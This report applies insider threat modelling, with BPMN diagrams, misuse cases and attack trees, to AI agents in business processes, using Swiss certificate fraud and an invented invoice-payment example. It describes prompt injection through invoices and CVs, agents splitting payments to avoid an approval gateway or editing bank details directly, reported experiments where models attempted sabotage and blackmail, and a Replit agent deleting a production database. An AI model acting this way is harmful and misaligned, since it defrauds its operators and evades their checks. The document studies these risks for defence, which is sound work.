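# Insider threat modelling from business process diagrams, applied to AI agents

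## Processes, insiders and AI agents

Insider threat modelling studies how the people and machines that an organisation trusts could harm it. In one form, an analyst goes through a diagram of a business process and asks how whoever performs each step could abuse it or cause damage by accident. The method was developed for human staff and ordinary software. Organisations now give some of the steps to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as write text. It is not obvious how much of the method applies to them.

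### The Swiss certificates

Switzerland began issuing COVID-19 certificates on 7 June 2021. A week earlier, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had invited outsiders to attack the system. *Results of the COVID-19 certificate security tests* (NCSC, 2021) lists 136 reported issues and vulnerabilities by 22 July, including false alarms. The tests covered the software that signs the certificates, the services that publish the keys for checking them, and the phone apps.

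At the end of 2021, the authorities in the canton of St Gallen cancelled about 8,000 false Covid-19 certificates. According to Swissinfo's *Thousands of fake Covid-19 certificates uncovered in Switzerland*, the police believed that people at private test centres with access to the national issuing system had sold them. The information on the certificates was untrue, but users with valid logins had issued them through the national system in the ordinary way.

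One court case shows how little skill this took. According to the indictment described in The Swiss Times' *Woman in Rorschach convicted of forging Covid certificates* (2024), a 26-year-old test-centre worker let acquaintances use her login, and they issued almost 2,500 vaccination certificates over seven meetings in her flat. Buyers in the canton paid 300 to 800 francs per certificate. Prosecutors put the worker's own earnings at 24,000 francs, and the court gave her a two-year conditional prison sentence, which was not yet final.

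Testing the signing software would not have stopped her. *The Danger Within* (Von der Assen, Hochuli et al., 2024) treats the affair as a weakness in the business process and points to the lack of background checks and of a two-person rule. A two-person rule is a form of separation of duties, which means that no single party may perform all the steps needed to cause a given harm. If each certificate had needed sign-off from another member of staff, the acquaintances would have had to find a second willing employee or deceive one.

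The problem was different for a doctor in the same canton, whose login allowed more than his role required. He had issued 409 recovery certificates. According to Bluewin's *St. Gallen doctor sentenced for false Covid-19 certificates* (2024), he said in his defence that the federal government had approved him as a "superuser", that the system then let him issue every kind of certificate, and that he had not known he was entitled to issue only test certificates. The court convicted him, though that verdict was also not yet final.

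### Drawing the work, and drawing its abuse

A business process diagram shows the steps an organisation takes to do a piece of work, who does each step, and what passes between them. The de facto standard for these diagrams is the Object Management Group's *Business Process Model and Notation* (BPMN, 2014).

In an invented example, a supplier emails an invoice to a company. The company's AI agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details in a register and prepares a payment. A finance manager approves the payment, and the agent sends the payment order to the bank.

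In BPMN, each step is a task, drawn as a box with rounded corners, and solid arrows show the order of the tasks. The company is a large rectangle called a pool, divided here into one lane for the agent and one for the manager. Each task sits in the lane of whoever performs it. The supplier and the bank have their own pools. Dashed arrows between pools show messages, such as the incoming invoice and the outgoing payment order. The purchase order is a data object, and the supplier register is a data store, which outlasts any single payment. These documents and records are all artefacts, meaning things that a step reads, changes or produces.

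The diagram shows how the work is meant to go, so security engineers borrowed from software design to describe how it can go wrong. In software design, a use case describes one complete interaction between a system and the actors outside it, which need not be human. A customer withdrawing cash from a machine is an example. In 1999 McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, proposed the "abuse case", an interaction of the same kind that ends in harm to the system, an actor or someone with a stake in the system. Under their definition, an interaction that reveals a secret key to the wrong party becomes an abuse case only when that party does something damaging with the key, such as posting it on a public website.

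Sindre and Opdahl (2000) arrived at nearly the same idea in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, and this report uses their term, "misuse case", from here on. A misuse case is a short description of a harmful use of a system, written as the counterpart of a normal use case. For the invented company, one would read, "Someone changes a supplier's bank details in the register, and the company pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account." This doesn't require breaking into anything. In a later paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they observe that many threats work largely through a system's normal functions, and they allow for accidental misuse.

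A misuse case says what could go wrong, and an attack tree breaks that down into the events that would bring it about. The standard illustration comes from the cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, who puts "open the safe" at the top and the ways of doing so underneath. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, among other things, and any one of these is enough, so an OR joins them. Learning the combination by eavesdropping takes two things together: the owner has to say it aloud, and the thief has to be listening. An AND joins those. (Schneier had applied for a patent on the technique in December 1996.)

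A small tree for the invoice process needs one of each. The company's money reaches a fraudster's account if:

- someone changes a supplier's bank details in the register before the company pays a genuine invoice; OR
- both of these happen:
  - the agent prepares a payment for a false invoice; AND
  - the manager approves that payment.

If the manager checks only that the invoice is genuine, anyone who can write to the register can cause the loss alone. The false invoice has to get past two parties.

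Safety engineers had been drawing almost the same diagrams, called fault trees, since the 1960s. Fault trees also join events by AND and OR, but the events are failures and need no attacker. *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (Bishop, Conboy and colleagues, 2014) describes how the technique spread from American space flight to nuclear power, chemical processing and health care, and applies it to insiders, with an election as the case. The method therefore draws on one tradition that starts from somebody who wants to do harm and another that starts from a bad outcome and works back to whatever could produce it.

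Both can serve threat modelling, in which experts build a simplified picture of the thing they want to protect and reason about what could happen to it. Von der Assen and colleagues place this work at design time, when a process is still fairly easy to change, and complain that most of it has dealt with technical systems and neglected the processes around them. Design-time analysis is also unusual in work on insiders. According to Bishop and colleagues, most efforts either watch logs for suspicious actions or use psychological and social evidence to predict which people might turn against their organisation. Bishop and colleagues instead look for the places in a process where an attack would succeed, whoever carried it out, and then change the process. Somebody must draw an accurate model and keep it up to date, so they recommend the method mainly for important processes that will run for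 a long time. They also acknowledge that enough insiders acting together can defeat any process, though better design can raise the number needed.

### Who counts as an insider

In ordinary usage, an insider is a trusted person with legitimate access. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The definition does not require malice, and the page lists carelessness and accidents among the threats, such as an employee mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. The word "person" excludes software from this definition.

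Bishop and colleagues define an insider as any agent that carries out part of a process and has access to an artefact that can affect the outcome, provided that access to the artefact is restricted. "Agent" here covers people, programs and devices. In their election example, the official who handles the paper ballot is an insider, and so is an electronic voting machine that records votes and adds them to the tally. A voter is not an insider, because the voter only asks someone or something else to record the vote.

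The two definitions part company in both directions:

| | CISA | Bishop and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test-centre worker with a login | Insider | Insider |
| Former employee who knows how the checks work but has no access left | Insider | Not an insider |
| Electronic voting machine that tallies votes | Not an insider | Insider |
| AI agent that can edit the supplier register | Not an insider | Insider |

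The second definition leaves out knowledge of an organisation, which can be dangerous even without access. Bishop and colleagues exclude it deliberately because they regard access as the more critical capability. This seems right for work with diagrams, because an analyst can mark which artefacts each party can read or change but has no comparable way to mark what each party knows. In the analysis of a process, an insider is therefore any person or machine whose part in the process gives it restricted access that could affect the outcome, whatever its intent.

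Official practice has changed more slowly. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found that most American government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel". The US agency revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI is about its use to deceive employees. The guide does not yet cover AI systems as insiders.

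### What an AI agent can do from inside

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that gives it a list of tools, such as "look up a supplier" or "prepare a payment". When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the task is complete.

The program needs credentials to do any of this. An administrator may give the agent its own account and access rights, or an employee may let it use theirs, in which case it can do whatever the employee can do in that system unless somebody restricts its access. Either way, the agent has delegated permissions, which are access rights it uses on behalf of a person or organisation. The supplier register can check that the credential is valid and covers the requested change, but not why the agent made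 the request.

Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that organisations are deploying agents with broad and often persistent access. BeyondTrust sells tools for restricting access, so Haber has an interest in saying this, but the doctor's superuser login posed the same problem. Agents can also put much more than an invoice at risk. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents that staff have built on the US Department of War's AI platform may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

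Suppose the invented company's money has gone to the wrong account and the agent prepared the payment. The agent may simply have made a mistake, by matching the invoice to the wrong supplier or miscopying a digit.

The agent may also have acted on someone else's instructions. A dishonest employee could have told it to make the payment. An outsider without a login could have done the same by adding a line to the invoice with instructions to use new bank details. This is called prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. People fall for similar tricks, and Bishop and colleagues' list of possible threats includes an employee who gives a password to a caller claiming to be from the help desk.

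The remaining possibility is agentic misalignment, in which an agent knowingly acts against its operator's instructions to pursue its own aim. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted sabotage and blackmail, but concede that behaviour in these controlled tests may not carry over to actual use.

All of these look the same on the process diagram, where one agent used one permission on one artefact and the money left. This is a strength of the diagram, because an analyst can find the weak step without first deciding which explanation is most likely. The similarity also gives some support to Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose.

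The claim is much less secure once motive is considered, because older parts of the method rely heavily on it. McDermott and Fox want a description of each abusing actor's resources, skills and objectives, and Sindre and Opdahl include a field for the misuser's profile in their template. Schneier uses the attacker's character to decide which branches of an attack tree deserve attention. An analyst worried about organised crime has to consider bribery, which can usually be ignored if the likely attackers are bored graduate students. Analysts can make reasonable guesses of this sort about human staff. A certificate was worth several hundred francs to a buyer and a test-centre worker could produce one alone, so it was easy to see who might be tempted. Analysts can't reason about an AI agent in quite the same way, because it has no living expenses and its role in the process gives little indication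 of what it might pursue. How far the method can be trusted with AI agents therefore depends on which parts of it rely only on access and which require knowing what the insider wants.

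## Drawing the process with the agent's real permissions in it

A BPMN diagram of the invented invoice process shows which tasks belong to the agent and which to the manager, but not what else the agent's credentials would let it do. An analyst therefore can't tell from the diagram whether the agent could send money to a fraudster without the manager's help.

### What the model has to record

Bishop and colleagues say that a process model must show the activities, the flow of artefacts, and who or what performs each activity, in a notation with precise meanings, before it can be analysed for insider attacks. They had people and voting machines in mind, but these requirements suit AI agents too.

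The activities include choices, repetitions and parallel work, as well as whatever people do when something goes wrong. These exceptions can account for many of the steps. *Experience Modeling and Analyzing Medical Processes* (Avrunin, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) describes chemotherapy at a Massachusetts hospital in 467 steps, 207 of which deal with exceptional situations. For blood transfusion, it was 37 of 248. Medical guidelines usually left out such details, and open-ended interviews with staff often missed them.

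For each activity, the model must show at least which artefacts go in and which come out. The state of Ohio once kept a list of voters in order of arrival, to stop people voting twice, and a list of ballots in the order they were cast, to verify electronic votes. *Iterative Analysis to Improve Key Properties of Critical Human-Intensive Processes* (Osterweil, Bishop and colleagues, 2017) points out that each list met a real requirement, but anyone who had both could match voters to their ballots without altering anything. Bishop and colleagues therefore distinguish sabotage, which requires permission to change an artefact, from leaking data, which requires only permission to read it. A model has to record both read and change permissions.

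The diagram also has to show who may perform each activity, and a job title can be too vague for this. In Bishop and colleagues' model of vote counting, an "ElectionOfficial" rescans ballots when the totals don't agree, and an "ElectionOfficial" may also carry out the random audit that ought to catch a bad rescan. Nothing in the model prevents one official from doing both. The county might always choose different people in practice, but the analysis can't take that into account unless the model includes the rule. Two boxes labelled "agent" raise the same problem, because they may stand for one program with one login.

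Finally, each symbol needs a single defined meaning, because an imprecise model can give only informal results. BPMN is fairly precise, but according to an open report in the Object Management Group's issue tracker, the specification describes one type of event in two ways, so it is unclear whether the process triggers the event or waits for it.

### Choosing a notation

Plain BPMN takes the least work, particularly for an organisation that already has the diagrams. It has symbols for activities, errors and documents, but *Towards SecureBPMN* (Cherdantseva, Hilton and Rana, 2012) reviewed the standard and found no dedicated element for access permissions, document sensitivity or threats. A modeller can add a text note instead, but *A Coarse-Grained Comparison of BPMN Extensions for Security Requirements Modelling* (Gaidels, Gaidukovs and Matulevičius) describes such notes as unclear and imprecise.

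Several groups have therefore extended BPMN. *A BPMN Extension for the Modeling of Security Requirements in Business Processes* (Rodriguez, Fernandez-Medina and Piattini, 2007) aims to let business analysts state security needs themselves while drawing the process. The extension adds padlocks to the diagram, each with a letter for one of five requirements: access control, integrity, privacy, attack detection, and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having taken part). The notation is easy to learn. However, a padlock mostly records what the analyst wants, and Gaidels and colleagues note that the extension cannot specify what should happen when a security measure fails.

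*SecureBPMN* (Brucker, Hang and colleagues, 2012), from a group led by researchers at the software company SAP, goes further with access by letting the modeller specify which roles may do what. (Cherdantseva and colleagues were developing a different extension under the same name.) The modeller can also add rules for separation of duties, binding of duty (the same person must do several tasks) and "need to know" (access is limited to the information a task requires). The rules apply to individual permissions instead of whole tasks, so a modeller can say that a travel request needs the approval of either two ordinary managers or one senior manager. The software then turns the model into access rules and enforces them while the process runs. This is a considerable advantage because a diagram that generates the permissions is less likely to differ from them, but the organisation has to run its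 process on software that supports this.

SecBPMN covers more kinds of security requirement. *Designing Secure Business Processes with SecBPMN* (Salnitri, Dalpiaz and Giorgini, 2017) provides eight security annotations. The confidentiality annotation lists who may read a document and who may write to it. An analyst can also draw a policy, such as "only the checker may write to the supplier register", and have software compare the diagram with it. The longest comparison in the paper's tests took about 15 seconds on a slow virtual machine. But the published algorithm reports success as soon as it finds one path through the process that satisfies the policy, even if an insider could take another path that violates it. The comparison also uses only the write permissions shown in the diagram, and others may have write access in the real system.

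The annotations can crowd a diagram. Salnitri and colleagues applied SecBPMN to air traffic management and produced four diagrams with 28 to 59 elements and 14 to 31 security annotations each. Gaidels and colleagues think such crowding makes the notation hard to read. But in Salnitri and colleagues' survey, 80% of the 25 people who compared medium-sized diagrams found SecBPMN more useful for defining secure processes than BPMN with written notes. In the same survey, 74% of 27 respondents who saw two diagrams with identical security information thought the SecBPMN version represented the more secure process. Salnitri and colleagues take this to mean that the notation makes security choices easier to see. It could also mean that security icons make people feel safe, which would hinder an analyst looking for weaknesses.

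Formal process languages are the most demanding option. Bishop and colleagues used Little-JIL, which defines each step's inputs, outputs, exceptions and type of performer precisely enough for software to derive fault trees from the model. Avrunin and colleagues used the same language in the hospital. Each of their two large models took more than a month of work, spread over a year or more, and specifying the requirements the process had to meet took about as long again. For the election model, Osterweil and colleagues read laws and procedure documents, interviewed officials at length and went back to them with drafts. One of the researchers also watched the counting over many elections and sometimes served as a deputy clerk.

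Describing a process can reveal problems before any software analyses the model. While describing chemotherapy, Avrunin and colleagues found that nurses had to verify a patient's height and weight before signing the treatment plan, but the scheduler would not book the visit to measure them until the plan was signed. Some nurses therefore signed plans without verifying the measurements, which could have led to a wrong dose. The hospital changed the process. A diagram copied from the official rules would have included a check that nurses skipped for some patients.

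For a seven-step payment process, a formal model is probably not worth this much work at the start. A plain BPMN diagram with a table of permissions beside it gives analysts most of what they need. Bishop and colleagues also use a table, to list the artefacts and performers of each step, and Brucker and colleagues moved access rules out of the diagram and into tables because many were too complex to draw intuitively.

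### What a box labelled "agent" hides

In standard BPMN, an AI agent drawn as a lane has only a name. *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2024) proposes adding the agent's role and a trust score from 0 to 100 for the reliability of its output. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats the diagram as the explicit model of the work, within which separate software runs the agents. A trust score is of limited use for insider analysis because an agent scored 95 can do the same damage as one scored 40 if both can edit the supplier register, even if the first is less likely to. The analyst needs to know what the agent can reach and what can influence it.

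The obvious place to start is comparing the permissions a step needs with those the agent holds. A diagram of the Swiss doctor's job would not have shown his "superuser" login. Removing permissions a step doesn't need is worthwhile, but Bishop and colleagues warn that role-based access control gives only weak protection against insiders, because someone who legitimately needs an artefact can still misuse it.

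Analysts should list the agent's tools separately, including those that no step in the diagram uses. A tool can allow much less than the credential behind it. If the only tool for the supplier register is "look up a supplier", the agent cannot directly change a record, even if its account has permission to. A general tool such as "run a database command" lets the agent do everything the account allows. The narrow tool also no longer restricts the agent if it can get the same credential another way, for example by running its own code on a machine where the password is stored.

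The diagram would normally show the invoice as a message from the supplier. But the agent also reads email threads, purchase order descriptions, comments in the supplier register and whatever its tools return. Any of this text could contain a prompt injection. It therefore helps to note who can write each piece of text as well as who can read it. If any employee can edit a comment field that the agent reads, any employee can use it to give the agent instructions, even though no arrow on the diagram connects them.

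A BPMN diagram usually follows one case from start to finish, so it can miss the effects of an agent's memory, which carries information from one case to the next. If the agent keeps notes on each supplier to process later invoices faster, a false note made while handling a small invoice in March could affect a large payment in June. Notes can also combine information that the process was designed to keep separate, as the two Ohio lists did. The diagram should show the memory as a data store that the agent can read and change, labelled with how long entries last and who can inspect them.

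The record should also include the version of the language model. Replacing the model doesn't change the diagram, but the new version may handle the same invoice differently, so earlier tests may no longer predict its behaviour well.

The analyst also needs to know on whose behalf the agent acts. If it borrows the login of the person who approves payments, it can approve the payments it has prepared, and the records will show that person's name. The diagram would still show two lanes and an approval, as if the two steps were separate. Existing notations are not much help. Salnitri and colleagues found that SecBPMN could not express a rule against handing an activity to a third party. Brucker (2013) lists delegation among the keywords of a later paper on SecureBPMN, but the invoice process needs something simpler, a written record of whose authority each credential carries.

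*Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes* (Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that models some of the agent's internal components. The example is a recruitment process with an AI agent made up of a language model, a tool-calling element and a memory. The framework links threats to these components and to the security properties the threats could violate. It then assigns required properties to the activities. Receiving applications must not expose the company's intellectual property, and selecting the best applications requires "response integrity", meaning that the selection is correct.

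An applicant could hide instructions in a CV telling the agent to rate it highly. In the framework, this prompt injection is a threat to the language model that can violate response integrity, which the selection activity requires. The agent is therefore unsuitable for selecting applicants on its own, and Engelberg and colleagues suggest that a person share the task and verify the results. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders.

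Engelberg and colleagues describe this as preliminary work. They had yet to automate the reasoning, compile a full list of threats or assess the framework with experts, so the example illustrates the idea but does not show that it finds problems an experienced analyst would miss. The framework also does not include the agent's access rights. For the invoice agent, it would presumably give the same correct warning about prompt injection whether the agent could change bank details or only read them, even though the possible losses are very different.

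### The invoice process and its permissions

A fuller version of the invented process has seven steps. The agent also updates suppliers' bank details, and a checker reviews those changes. A finance officer replaces the manager and approves only payments of €5,000 or more.

The numbers in the table identify the steps but do not give a strict order. Steps 3 and 6 happen only when a supplier asks to change its bank details, which most invoices do not involve. The agent submits a change request, and the new details take effect if the checker accepts them. The bank's system releases payments below €5,000 as soon as the agent prepares them, and larger ones once the finance officer approves them. If an invoice does not match its purchase order, the agent emails the supplier to ask why.

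| Step | Performer | Artefacts | Permission needed | Permission held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive invoices | AI agent | Reads emails; creates invoice records | Read the invoice mailbox; create invoice records | Read and delete anything in the mailbox; create and edit invoice records |
| 2. Match invoices to purchase orders | AI agent | Reads invoice records and purchase orders; records the match | Read both; record a match; email suppliers about mismatches | Read both; record a match; edit purchase orders; email anyone |
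| 3. Update suppliers' bank details | AI agent | Reads suppliers' emails; creates change requests | Submit a change request | Submit a change request; edit existing entries in the supplier register directly |
| 4. Prepare payments | AI agent | Reads matched invoices and the supplier register; creates payments | Read both; create payments for matched invoices | Read both; create payments to any supplier in the register, with or without an invoice |
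| 5. Approve payments of €5,000 or more | Finance officer | Reads payments and invoices; records approvals | Read both; approve payments | As needed |
| 6. Review changed bank details | Checker | Reads change requests; updates the supplier register | Read requests; accept or reject them | As needed |
| 7. Release the money | Bank system | Reads payments and approvals; debits the company's account | Debit the account for small payments and approved large ones | As needed |

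The agent has its own account and keeps its notes on suppliers from one invoice to the next. To keep the example simple, the finance officer, the checker and the bank's system have exactly the permissions they need. In a real company, the analyst should fill in their rows as suspiciously as the agent's.

An analyst can work out the fourth column from the process by asking what each step reads and changes. Software can do some of this. *Architectural Alignment of Access Control Requirements Extracted from Business Processes* presents an automated way to extract access requirements from process models, turn them into permissions for roles and identify violations in the design of the company's software. The column also has to cover exceptions. Without the rule about mismatched invoices, permission to send email would look unnecessary, and an administrator who removed it would break the process.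 The fifth column has to come from the mailbox, the purchasing software, the register and the payment software themselves, because the project's documentation tends to describe what somebody intended to grant.

Step 3 shows why the comparison is useful. Suppose the administrator gave the agent the role of the clerk who used to do this work and sometimes corrected suppliers' addresses in the register. The role allows direct edits to every field, including the bank details, and the checker sees only change requests. The diagram shows a false change having to get past the checker, but the permissions in the table let the agent make the change directly and then prepare a payment of €4,000, which nobody has to approve.

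The table lists permissions by step, which makes the agent look more restricted than it is. Unless the company issues a separate credential for each step, the agent holds all the permissions all the time, so it can already edit the register and create payments while it is reading an unfamiliar supplier's email in step 1.

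## Annotating each step with misuse cases

The permissions table shows that the invoice agent can edit the supplier register directly. To find out how this could cause a loss, an analyst writes misuse cases for each step, deciding who might start the harmful sequence, what they would exploit and what they would damage.

### Drawing misuse cases

A use case diagram shows a system's users as stick figures and what they do with it as ovals. Sindre and Opdahl add harmful counterparts of both to the same diagram in inverted colours, so a black oval is a misuse case and a black figure is a "misuser". An arrow labelled "threaten" runs from a misuse case to the normal activity it endangers, and one labelled "mitigate" runs from a protective measure to the misuse case.

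In an example from Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation*, a user stores private information, an attacker threatens that storage by stealing the information, and encryption mitigates the theft. Sindre and Opdahl's early diagrams used "prevents" and "detects" instead of "mitigates". Røstad considers "mitigates" more accurate because a countermeasure rarely removes a threat entirely.

Since Sindre and Opdahl allow for accidental misuse, an analyst can draw an AI agent as a misuser without deciding whether it meant any harm.

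Røstad adds separate symbols for insiders and vulnerabilities to the original notation, which linked each misuse case directly to the activity it threatened without showing the weakness that made it possible. An insider is a misuser who belongs to a group with authorised access to whatever is under attack, and a vulnerability is a weakness that misusers may exploit. Both symbols are grey, and an "exploit" arrow connects the threat to the vulnerability.

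Røstad developed the extension after supervising a project on access to hospital records. Record systems normally use a patient's ward to decide which staff may open the patient's record. In an emergency there may be no time to register the patient on a ward, so staff can override the restriction. The override has to be available at all times, so staff can also use it to snoop. Røstad's diagram marks it as a vulnerability, with auditing and awareness training as mitigations.

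A hospital's override and the agent's ability to edit the register directly would both appear as grey ovals, although the hospital needs its override and no step of the invoice process needs direct edits by the agent. It helps to note beside each vulnerability whether the process depends on it, because the company can remove the ones it doesn't need.

A diagram of prompt injection needs two figures, the outsider who wrote the text and the agent that acted on it. If it showed only the outsider, the register would seem safe as long as outsiders have no login. An analyst who saw only the agent could overlook that anyone able to email the company can start the sequence.

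Røstad also gives a procedure in which the analyst lists the normal users and activities, then possible outside attackers and insiders, then what each might want to achieve, and then which activities they could exploit to achieve it. The analyst then defines security requirements and repeats the procedure until the result seems reasonably complete. Røstad allows the middle steps to overlap, which helps with AI agents. An agent's possible goals are hard to identify, but the permissions table already shows what it could exploit, so the analyst can start there.

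### Looking up threats from the diagram

An analyst who starts with an empty page will mostly find threats they have seen before. Von der Assen and colleagues built a tool at the University of Zurich that suggests threats from an ordinary BPMN diagram.

The underlying list comes from Hochuli's (2024) thesis, *Design and Implementation of an Insider Threat Modeling System*, which collected 99 insider threats from five published sources. Hochuli sorted them under five security principles. Three are the standard principles of confidentiality, integrity (data stays accurate and complete) and availability. The other two are accountability (someone can trace an action to whoever took it) and authenticity (users and messages are genuine).

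Hochuli then merged similar threats into 18 groups. Tampering with browser cookies, for example, became part of "data corruption", because a process diagram rarely shows whether a system runs in a browser.

Each group is linked to the types of BPMN element where an insider could carry it out. For instance, an insider could view confidential data wherever the process stores data or receives a message. The user chooses the security principles that matter most and uploads a diagram. The software then lists every threat that belongs to a chosen principle and fits an element in the diagram.

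An expert has to go through the list and keep the threats that seem realistic, because the diagram leaves out many existing controls. The tool might suggest credential theft, for example, when staff already need a fingerprint to log in. It then colours each element by the number of threats that remain, although von der Assen and colleagues warn that more threats do not necessarily mean more risk.

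The first trial used a real process from a company that provides IT for social insurance organisations, in which a clerk handles a request for an insurance number and card in ten tasks. The final report contained seven types of threat across thirteen elements: an insider could acquire, view, transfer, corrupt or delete data, manipulate system controls, or install malware.

The company's security chief, the chief's deputy and the process architect judged all of these relevant. The company had already considered them and had controls in place. This supports the tool's accuracy, but it also means the company learned of no new threats.

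The security chief named some missing threats: injection attacks, in which someone enters text that a system runs as a command, privilege escalation, social engineering, and a database query complex enough to overload the system. Hochuli's list included privilege escalation and social engineering, under accountability and authenticity. But *Threat Identification and Mitigation using Process Models* (Sager and Hochuli, 2025) reports that the company had chosen only confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the software had apparently discarded both threats before anyone could consider them. The list links overload attacks only to automated tasks, so the software would not suggest one for a data store.

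In the second trial, a security engineer with no background in voting used the tool on Swiss postal voting. The engineer read a published description of the process, drew it in BPMN and chose integrity and confidentiality as the main concerns. The exercise took two hours. Without filtering, the tool would have produced 52 threats. Choosing the two principles and removing threats that seemed unrealistic left 16 threats across ten elements of the diagram.

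A reviewer who had helped write the published description found all 16 highly relevant. The tool had also highlighted the places the reviewer considered most sensitive, including the municipal storage where votes wait for counting. But the threat of destroying or hiding votes was missing, because the list classes deletion as a threat to availability, which the engineer had not chosen.

Von der Assen and colleagues mention, in the tool's favour, that a local election official destroyed voting material in 2020 and changed the result, and that the engineer did not know this. The tool had pointed to the right part of the process, but it had also filtered out the kind of attack the official carried out.

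The same thing could easily happen with the invoice process. A company worried about fraud might choose integrity and leave out availability. It would then overlook the agent's permission to delete anything in the invoice mailbox. Deleting a supplier's complaint about not being paid could hide a fraud. The reviewer of the voting trial thought every principle was relevant there. For a seven-step process, it seems safer to consider every threat and exclude only the unrealistic ones.

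### What changes when an agent replaces a clerk

In BPMN, a task that a person performs with software is a user task, and one that software performs by itself is a service task. If the company's clerk used to update bank details and the AI agent now does so, step 3 changes from a user task to a service task. The change would remove five of the seven threat groups that Hochuli's mapping attaches to the clerk's task:

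| Threat group | Clerk's user task | Agent's service task |
|---|---|---|
| Data corruption | Yes | Yes |
| Data deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of privileges | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised privilege elevation | Yes | No |
| Circumventing system controls | Yes | No |
| Manipulating system controls | Yes | No |
| Impersonation | Yes | No |
| Malicious code modification | No | Yes |
| Overloading the system | No | Yes |
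| Overloading the network | No | Yes |

This is reasonable for conventional software, which does the same thing each time unless somebody changes the code, but wrong for the invoice agent, which inherited the clerk's role and could misuse its privileges in much the same ways. An analyst using the tool should look up agent steps under both types.

The mapping also attaches social engineering only to messages that the process sends, presumably on the assumption that the insider does the deceiving. An agent can also be deceived, through prompt injection, but the tool would not suggest a misuse case like this for the emails that arrive in step 1.

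Finally, Hochuli leaves out gateways, the diamond shapes that mark decisions in BPMN, assuming that the software running the process controls them and is secure. In the invoice process, one gateway sends payments of €5,000 or more to the finance officer. The agent could avoid it without attacking any software by splitting a payment of €8,000 into two of €4,000.

### Letting a language model draft the threats

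Filtering the list takes time and expertise, so Sager and Hochuli gave much of the work to a language model. The user uploads the diagram and answers questions about the process, the people involved and the supporting systems. The software searches Hochuli's list for threats that resemble this material and passes them to the model. For each vulnerable step, the model names a threat, describes the possible damage and suggests countermeasures.

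Sager and Hochuli compared six models on the insurance process from the first trial. Four small models, which they ran on their own computer, proposed a total of 83 threats, but only 20 were viable. These models invented process steps, repeated themselves and put threats under the wrong principles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 32 threats, of which 17 were viable, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 proposed 23, of which 22 were viable.

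The two researchers judged viability themselves. To count as viable, a threat had to fit the chosen principles, refer to a recognisable step and not repeat another threat, but it could contain one mistake. These criteria test whether the output is usable more than whether anyone could carry out the attack.

Two security consultants reviewed Claude's output in separate interviews. Both thought attempts to overload the system were unlikely or would do little damage in such a manual process. One considered code manipulation implausible because caseworkers usually have no access to the source code.

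They also named threats the model had missed. One suggested that an insider could generate social security numbers in bulk, and the other that staff might avoid assigned tasks or forward cases improperly. Both still found the output useful as a starting point, though the evidence comes from two people and one process.

Newer models have superseded all six, so the counts are a poor guide to how well current language models can do the same task. But a better model would still need the right information. One consultant complained that the tool reported threats without allowing for the controls a company already had. In the invoice process, the diagram alone does not show that the agent can edit the register directly. Anyone who tries this should also give the model the permissions table, and should treat the result as confidential, since it amounts to a list of ways to steal from the company.

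### Questions to ask about an agent's step

The Zurich list draws on literature about human insiders. For AI agents, the obvious supplement is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026 from OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 researchers, companies and other organisations. Several companies that praised it in the announcement sell security products for agents, so they benefit from attention to these risks. The list is nonetheless in regular use, and OWASP still sorted incidents by it in its review of the third quarter of 2026.

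Some of the ten entries in OWASP's list describe a cause, such as a compromised component, and others describe a consequence, such as an error that spreads from one agent to the next, so one incident can fall under several entries. The six questions below are meant to help an analyst identify what could go wrong at a single step. The grouping is this report's own, not OWASP's.

1. Could the agent do more than the step requires?
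2. Could it act on the wrong object?
3. Could it obey text that it was only supposed to read?
4. Could it act for someone with no authority to ask?
5. Could it leave out something the process needs?
6. Could it report something false about what it did or found?

The table lists the ten entries, named as in the announcement *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), with the questions most likely to reveal each one.

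| OWASP entry | What happens | Most relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Someone else's text changes what the agent sets out to do | 3 |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | 1, 2 |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses authority that it should not have for the task | 1, 4 |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is compromised | All |
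| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | 1, 3 |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later work | 3, 6 |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes or alters messages between agents | 4 |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | 6 |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person accepts the agent's false assurance | 6 |
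| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | All |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a presentation by Sotiropoulos, who helped lead the work on the list, describes an agent doing too much. A coding agent on the Replit platform invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. OWASP's separate list for language model applications has an entry called "excessive agency", for systems with more freedom to act than they need. According to the security company ReversingLabs, it rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026. In the invoice process, the permissions table largely shows where the agent can do more than its job requires. For example, in step 4 it can create a payment without any invoice.

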